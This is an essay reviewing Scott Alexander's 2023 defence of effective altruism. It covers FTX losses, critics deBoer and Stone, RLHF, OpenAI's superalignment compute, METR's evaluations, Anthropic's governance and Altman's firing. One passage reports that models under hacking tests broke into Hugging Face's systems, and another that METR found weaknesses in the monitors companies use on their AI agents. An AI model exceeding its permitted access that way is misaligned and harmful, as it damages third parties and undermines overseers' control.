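The rates are so far apart because $5,000 is what a donor can save a life for, while $10 million is the value economists place on saving one. Saving a life can cost so little because some children still lack nets and medicines that cost a few dollars. Economists derive the $10 million from what Americans will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

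The higher rate, $10 million a life, suits the harm to FTX's customers better, because very little of the money they lost would have gone to bed nets. The $5,000 rate applies to donations to GiveWell's charities, though not to $10 billion of them, because the cost of saving a life would rise as the cheapest opportunities ran out. But the $10 million rate is for Americans. FTX had customers in many countries, and losing $1,000 hurts a poor person more. Even at $1 million a life, the loss is equivalent to between 5,000 and 10,000 lives, far fewer than 200,000.

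On the money alone, then, the FTX collapse doesn't cancel out the malaria work. This calculation leaves out the damage to trust, which has no agreed dollar value, and the money customers later recovered. It also attributes the whole fraud to EA, as Alexander's rule for credit would if applied to harm. A counterfactual test would probably assign EA less of the blame, but it would also reduce the estimate of 200,000 lives saved.

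### DeBoer's shell game

Freddie deBoer called effective altruism "a shell game". He argued that everyone who sincerely gives to charity wants to do as much good as possible, so EA deserves no special credit for wanting it. As Alexander understood him, deBoer thinks that EA's concern with animal suffering, existential risk and AI sets it apart, and that those beliefs are foolish. If deBoer is right, the malaria figures don't support EA in particular, because any decent donor would approve of bed nets.

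Alexander replied the day after his original post, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*. He wrote that many people share the ideal but few act on it. He defined effective altruists as people who give away a fixed share of their income, traditionally a tenth, or work for a charity. They also choose causes as seriously as a hedge fund manager picks stocks, preferably with some arithmetic, and then follow through. He guessed that fewer than a tenth of people meet the first condition and fewer than a tenth of those meet the second. When people tell him they hate how EA focuses on AI instead of mosquito nets, he asks whether they donate to nets, and they almost never do.

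Alexander offers himself as evidence that people need help to act on their beliefs. He says he probably wouldn't give much without the Giving What We Can pledge, because he always needs the money for something else. Each year he means to look for neglected charities, remembers on 27 December that he hasn't, and usually gives to GiveWell's top-ranked charity. He eats meat if it is in front of him, so having vegetarian friends helps. He compares the help he gets from EA to Alcoholics Anonymous, noting that many drinkers want to stop but only some join. He acknowledges that religions and political groups have their own ways of helping people act on their beliefs.

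This answers half of deBoer's argument. Wanting to do good is common, but giving away a tenth of one's income after working out where it will help most is rare, so EA does have something distinctive and commendable. Alexander says much less about AI and animals. He points out that any movement looks controversial once critics remove the parts everyone accepts, but this is true of good and bad movements alike. He also says that anyone who tries serious analysis will feel drawn to concern about existential risk, which deBoer would dispute.

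Alexander then checked whether he was "being a giant hypocrite". He saw wokeness as a modern intensification of anti-racism, a movement he credited with freeing the slaves and ending segregation. Yet he mostly criticised it for comparatively small failures, such as the unfair cancellation of academics, so he asked why people should judge EA by its big successes. One answer was to judge each policy separately, but he thought this ignored how much of a person's influence comes from the movements they support. He preferred to ask what a little more support would do now. Critics of wokeness think more power for anti-racism wouldn't free any more slaves, whereas he argued that an extra bed net still did almost as much good as in 2013. He conceded that an extra AI safety researcher did less good than in 2013, though the world still had only a few hundred, or perhaps a thousand.

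The effect of additional support is a better test of EA than the post's list of past achievements, and a harder one to pass. The list shows what support for the movement has produced so far, but further support may produce something else. Past results are a good guide for somebody about to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, but EA's record on bed nets is little help in deciding whether the movement should have more influence in Washington. Alexander admitted that he didn't know exactly what another unit of power for EA would mean. He made only the weaker claim that people who want to do more good should consider using EA's tools.

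### Stone's search for EA in the tax data

The demographer Lyman Stone published *Why Effective Altruism Is Bad* in 2024, and Alexander quoted and answered much of it in *Contra Stone On EA* on Astral Codex Ten. Stone tried to measure whether EA makes people more generous. He found that Google searches for EA-related terms were common enough to register only in the San Francisco Bay Area and Boston, so he used American tax data to check charitable giving there. Both areas gave slightly more than average, but their lead had not grown since 2010, when the movement was taking off. He concluded that EA had had "little or no effect on overall charitableness".

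Alexander replied that the method couldn't have detected an effect. He estimated that the world had about 10,000 active effective altruists. If a quarter of them live in the Bay Area, they make up 2,500 of its 10 million people, or one in 4,000. Alexander calculates that if the average person gives 3% of their income and the average effective altruist gives 10%, effective altruists raise the regional average from 3% to 3.0025%. The result should be about 3.00175%, because he added the full 10 percentage points for each effective altruist instead of the 7-point difference.

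Alexander's error doesn't undermine his point, and the correct figure slightly strengthens his case against Stone. The scale on Stone's graph rises in steps of half a percentage point. Moving the average by one step would take about 700,000 effective altruists in the Bay Area, rather than the 500,000 Alexander gives.

In an old survey of Alexander's blog readers, 773 effective altruists gave an average of 6% of their income, compared with 1.5% for 3,118 other readers. But the survey doesn't show whether EA made its members more generous or they were already generous when they joined. Stone's data fit the more modest conclusion that EA hasn't changed how much whole regions give. Alexander accepts that EA hasn't succeeded as a mass movement and says that nobody claimed it had.

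Stone also asked why a movement that claims to know where money does the most good spreads it over bed nets, kidney donation, shrimp welfare and AI. Alexander replied that the charities he deals with most can typically absorb between $100,000 and $1 million each, while Open Philanthropy had $10 billion, so a large funder soon has to move on to the next-best programme. He added that people disagree about whether shrimp matter, and no charity evaluator can settle that for them. Stone also complained that much of the money for AI and other catastrophic risks just pays white-collar wages. Alexander asked whether Stone would turn down a donation that paid a researcher to cure cancer. In that example the research succeeds, but Stone doubts that the AI work will.

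Like titotal, Stone questioned EA's counterfactual impact. He argued that people had long known how to reduce malaria deaths, and that groups such as Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), which studies ways to fight poverty, specialised more in careful trials. He saw no evidence that EA's involvement did more good than similar donations through comparable organisations. Alexander answered that GiveWell recommends charities to donors and IPA doesn't. Without GiveWell, he wrote, about $250 million a year would not reach charities that IPA likes. He compared Stone to someone who sees no need for grocery stores because farms already produce food. Alexander is right that the two organisations do different jobs. But some of GiveWell's donors were already looking for a good charity when they found it, and part of their money might have reached the same programmes anyway.

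## How the post's claims have held up since 2024

Alexander's claims about AI were the hardest to check in November 2023. Court testimony, company documents and three years of events have made most of them easier to judge. In several, he credited EA with more than it had at the time, but one has held up much better than he could have expected.

### RLHF

In a footnote, Alexander attributes the original RLHF paper to OpenAI's safety team, but this is only partly true. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) lists two of its six authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, at OpenAI. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Tom Brown gave no employer.

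"Developed" is also a little generous. The paper cites "a long line of work" on learning from human ratings, and its algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. The paper describes its main contribution as making that approach work with modern neural networks and on much harder tasks.

Their system shows a person two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and asks which is better. A second model learns from many such answers to predict a reward for any behaviour, and the system trains to maximise the predicted reward. If the model predicts total rewards of a and b for two clips, it puts the chance that a person prefers the first at e^a / (e^a + e^b), so a one-point lead means a 73% chance. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, though nobody knew how to write a scoring rule for one.

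Alexander says the first raters were volunteers from the rationalist and EA communities. According to the paper, contractors provided the feedback in its experiments, though volunteers may have helped with earlier trials.

RLHF did matter a great deal to ChatGPT, and companies still use it. But OpenAI warned in July 2023 that RLHF would not scale to superintelligence, because it relies on people being able to judge what the AI does. Since 2024 companies have also relied more on training models with tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs.

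### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Alexander wrote that EA had helped convince OpenAI to give "20% of company resources" to a team working on future superintelligences. OpenAI had pledged only 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years, which left out staff, cash and any chips it bought later. The pledge was also for the problem as a whole, and although OpenAI called its new Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", it expected many other teams to contribute. Alexander cites nothing to show that effective altruists influenced the decision.

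OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised 20% and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

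It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because it never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. One source said it could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the most generous reading, OpenAI still had three years left, but closing its chief research bet within a year seems inconsistent with keeping a four-year promise.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting chips after the OpenAI board crisis. Sutskever never returned to work, and nobody else on the team had the standing to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had existed since the team began. If the five are right, the failed firing helped undo one of the achievements on Alexander's list, which makes it harder to call the firing a minor mistake.

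### From ARC Evals to METR

The weaker of the post's two wordings, that companies "work with" ARC Evals, is accurate, though these early arrangements were informal pilots. ARC Evals had tested early versions of GPT-4, but OpenAI wrote in its report on the model that the testers had not seen the released version and could not train the model further themselves.

The group became an independent non-profit called METR on 4 December 2023, within days of the post. METR's *Updates* show that its work has grown since then. In 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and found weaknesses in the systems both companies use to monitor their AI agents. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

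METR has also come to doubt that testing a model before release is enough, and argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous while still inside the company. This happened in 2026, when several models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, one of them unreleased, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

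In October 2026 Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable worry, but removing the evidence leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

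OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad it was happening at all and praised the choice of partners, but agreed it fell short of Altman's pledge.

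Of the post's AI claims, this one has held up best. Alexander overstated what companies had agreed to in 2023, but they have since given METR far more access than either version of his sentence describes, though that access still depends on their consent.

### Who controls Anthropic

Alexander wrote that EA "continue[s] to have majority control" of Anthropic, because most members of its governing trust were effective altruists. The trust didn't have majority control yet. A month before the post, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), Anthropic's outside lawyers on the arrangement, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would gain the right to elect most of the board "over time", for which Anthropic had set a limit of four years. Pasricha, in *The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic*, described an early stage when the trust controlled one of five board seats. A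 large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Alexander's claim that most of the trustees were effective altruists was better supported. The first five included the interim head of Effective Ventures US (part of the organisation that had grown out of the Centre for Effective Altruism), the head of Evidence Action (the charity that runs the water programme on Alexander's list), and Christiano. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, had been a managing director of GiveWell. Working with EA organisations doesn't make someone an effective altruist, but "most" was a fair guess.

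The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The board then had seven directors, including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, who had worked in the first Trump White House. The trust now has the power Alexander described and has used it to appoint prominent executives with no obvious roots in EA. A newer trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has a background in law, governance and international affairs.

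The post's $30 billion valuation of Anthropic was also optimistic. That figure was the top of the range investors were reportedly discussing in late 2023, and the next funding round valued the company at about $18 billion. By February 2026 investors valued it at $380 billion. EA's part in founding Anthropic has turned out to matter much more than the post suggested, whatever one thinks of the company.

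### Two governments

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The British government had turned its AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute a few weeks before the post. It renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and still uses it to test advanced models.

The US government later returned to independent testing of AI, an idea EA had promoted. By October 2026 Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. By then many people outside EA also wanted such testing, so the accord is hard to count among the movement's achievements.

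### Why the board fired Altman

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the firing. It found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond to its concerns.

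OpenAI released only a summary, so the testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company is more useful. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused Altman of betraying its non-profit mission. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever describes a 52-page memo that he sent to the three independent directors. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he thought the right response was to fire him. He said that Adam D'Angelo had most likely asked for the memo, and that most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati. At the trial in May 2026, he confirmed that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

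Helen Toner's testimony fits this account. According to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026), she said that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point and that the directors saw a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". She also said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Shivon Zilis, another former director, recalled "extreme concern" on the board about that launch, though she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

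Altman denied being dishonest. The jury never decided who was right, because it found that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

This evidence badly weakens the theory that EA ideology drove the firing. Sutskever, Murati and D'Angelo, none of whom belonged to the movement, all helped build the case against Altman. Safety was still part of the background. Tasha McCauley testified that directors doubted whether they were really overseeing the company just as the stakes for AI safety were "going to get a lot higher", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a new model needed to go before a safety board. That complaint concerns both honesty and safety, so WilmerHale probably separates the two too sharply.

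The best remaining evidence for EA influence comes from the days after the firing. According to *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Chelsea_Sun, 2025), the directors seriously discussed merging with Anthropic and putting Amodei in charge. OpenAI's lawyer emphasized the personal ties. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. These ties would have made a merger look terrible, but they don't explain why Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a year.

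The charge of incompetence has held up much better. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He was not a neutral judge, since he had voted for the firing and had relayed serious allegations from Murati without checking them with the people involved. He also recalled executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner replying that this would be consistent with its mission. OpenAI's charter puts humanity first, so it allows for that answer in principle, but the answer was unlikely to calm employees who were about to quit.

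### What FTX's customers got back

Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in March 2024. That October a bankruptcy court approved a plan to pay most FTX customers about 119% of what the exchange owed them when it failed, which on paper is full repayment with interest.

But the plan valued their accounts at November 2022 prices, when the cryptocurrency market was close to its lowest point. A customer with one bitcoin had a claim for about $16,900 and could expect roughly $20,000. By the time the court approved the plan, $20,000 bought about a third of a bitcoin. Customers also went more than two years without their money, and those who sold their claims early, for cents on the dollar, missed the recovery.

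The recovery also owed a good deal to luck. FTX had put $500 million into Anthropic, and its administrators sold the shares for about $1.3 billion. They could have made far more by waiting. Fortune reported in a November 2026 headline that Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried once worked, was poised for a $35 billion windfall from Anthropic shares it had bought in the bankruptcy. That windfall would be larger than Alexander's estimate of Anthropic's entire value.

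The repayments don't undo the fraud. Bankman-Fried took deposits that customers had not agreed to lend him and exposed them to risks they knew nothing about. At sentencing, Kaplan compared him to a thief who bets his loot in Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter sentence for paying it back. The repayments do change the estimate in Alexander's retraction, which put the destruction at $5 billion to $10 billion. Measured in 2022 dollars, most customers lost almost nothing in the end, so the lasting harm lies more in the damage to trust, the years of waiting and the gains they missed.

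### Malaria since the post

Alexander wrote "saved" in the past tense in 2023, though many of the deaths he counted as prevented would have happened later. Most of that time has now passed. A treated net lasts about three years, so the nets that the Against Malaria Foundation was handing out in 2023 have already provided most of their protection. Those it planned for 2024 and 2025 will protect people for a while longer. If the nets worked as well as assumed in the models, "saved" is much more accurate now than it was in 2023. But nobody has counted the children who survived, so the total is still an estimate.

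The malaria vaccines on Alexander's list have also done well. The World Health Organization cleared R21 for purchase by UN agencies in December 2023, and African countries began adding R21 and the older RTS,S to their routine childhood vaccinations in 2024. EA had only supported the trials, so most of the credit belongs to others.

Foreign aid has become less dependable. In early 2025 the Trump administration froze much of US aid, disrupting the President's Malaria Initiative, which had helped pay to deliver the foundation's nets. Private donors, including those in EA, can do more good when governments pull back, but a charity that buys nets for $2 each still needs someone to deliver them to villages.

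### Did EA become popular again?

Alexander urged his readers to join quickly, "before the metronome swings back and all of this becomes popular again". Three years later, EA has regained little popularity. Senior figures in the Trump administration were attacking it by name in September 2026, as Scribner reported, and Torres was still attacking it from the other side. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, though its name had never included "effective altruism".

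Some effective altruist work has become respectable without being called EA. METR's backers have included the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund run by TED, and the same administration whose officials attack EA has asked AI companies to accept outside evaluators. Alexander's prediction looks more accurate if it was about EA's ideas, but by "all of this" he surely meant the movement too.

Money could change EA's situation faster than reputation could. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in May 2026, according to Ortutay and O'Brien, and Astral Codex Ten lists Dustin Moskovitz, the investor Jaan Tallinn and several EA organisations among its original backers. The company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. They haven't promised it to EA causes, but even a modest share would be a lot of money for a movement that Alexander put at about 10,000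 active people in 2024. Such donations would also tie EA's finances more closely to an AI company, four years after the movement lost its last great fortune in the collapse of FTX.
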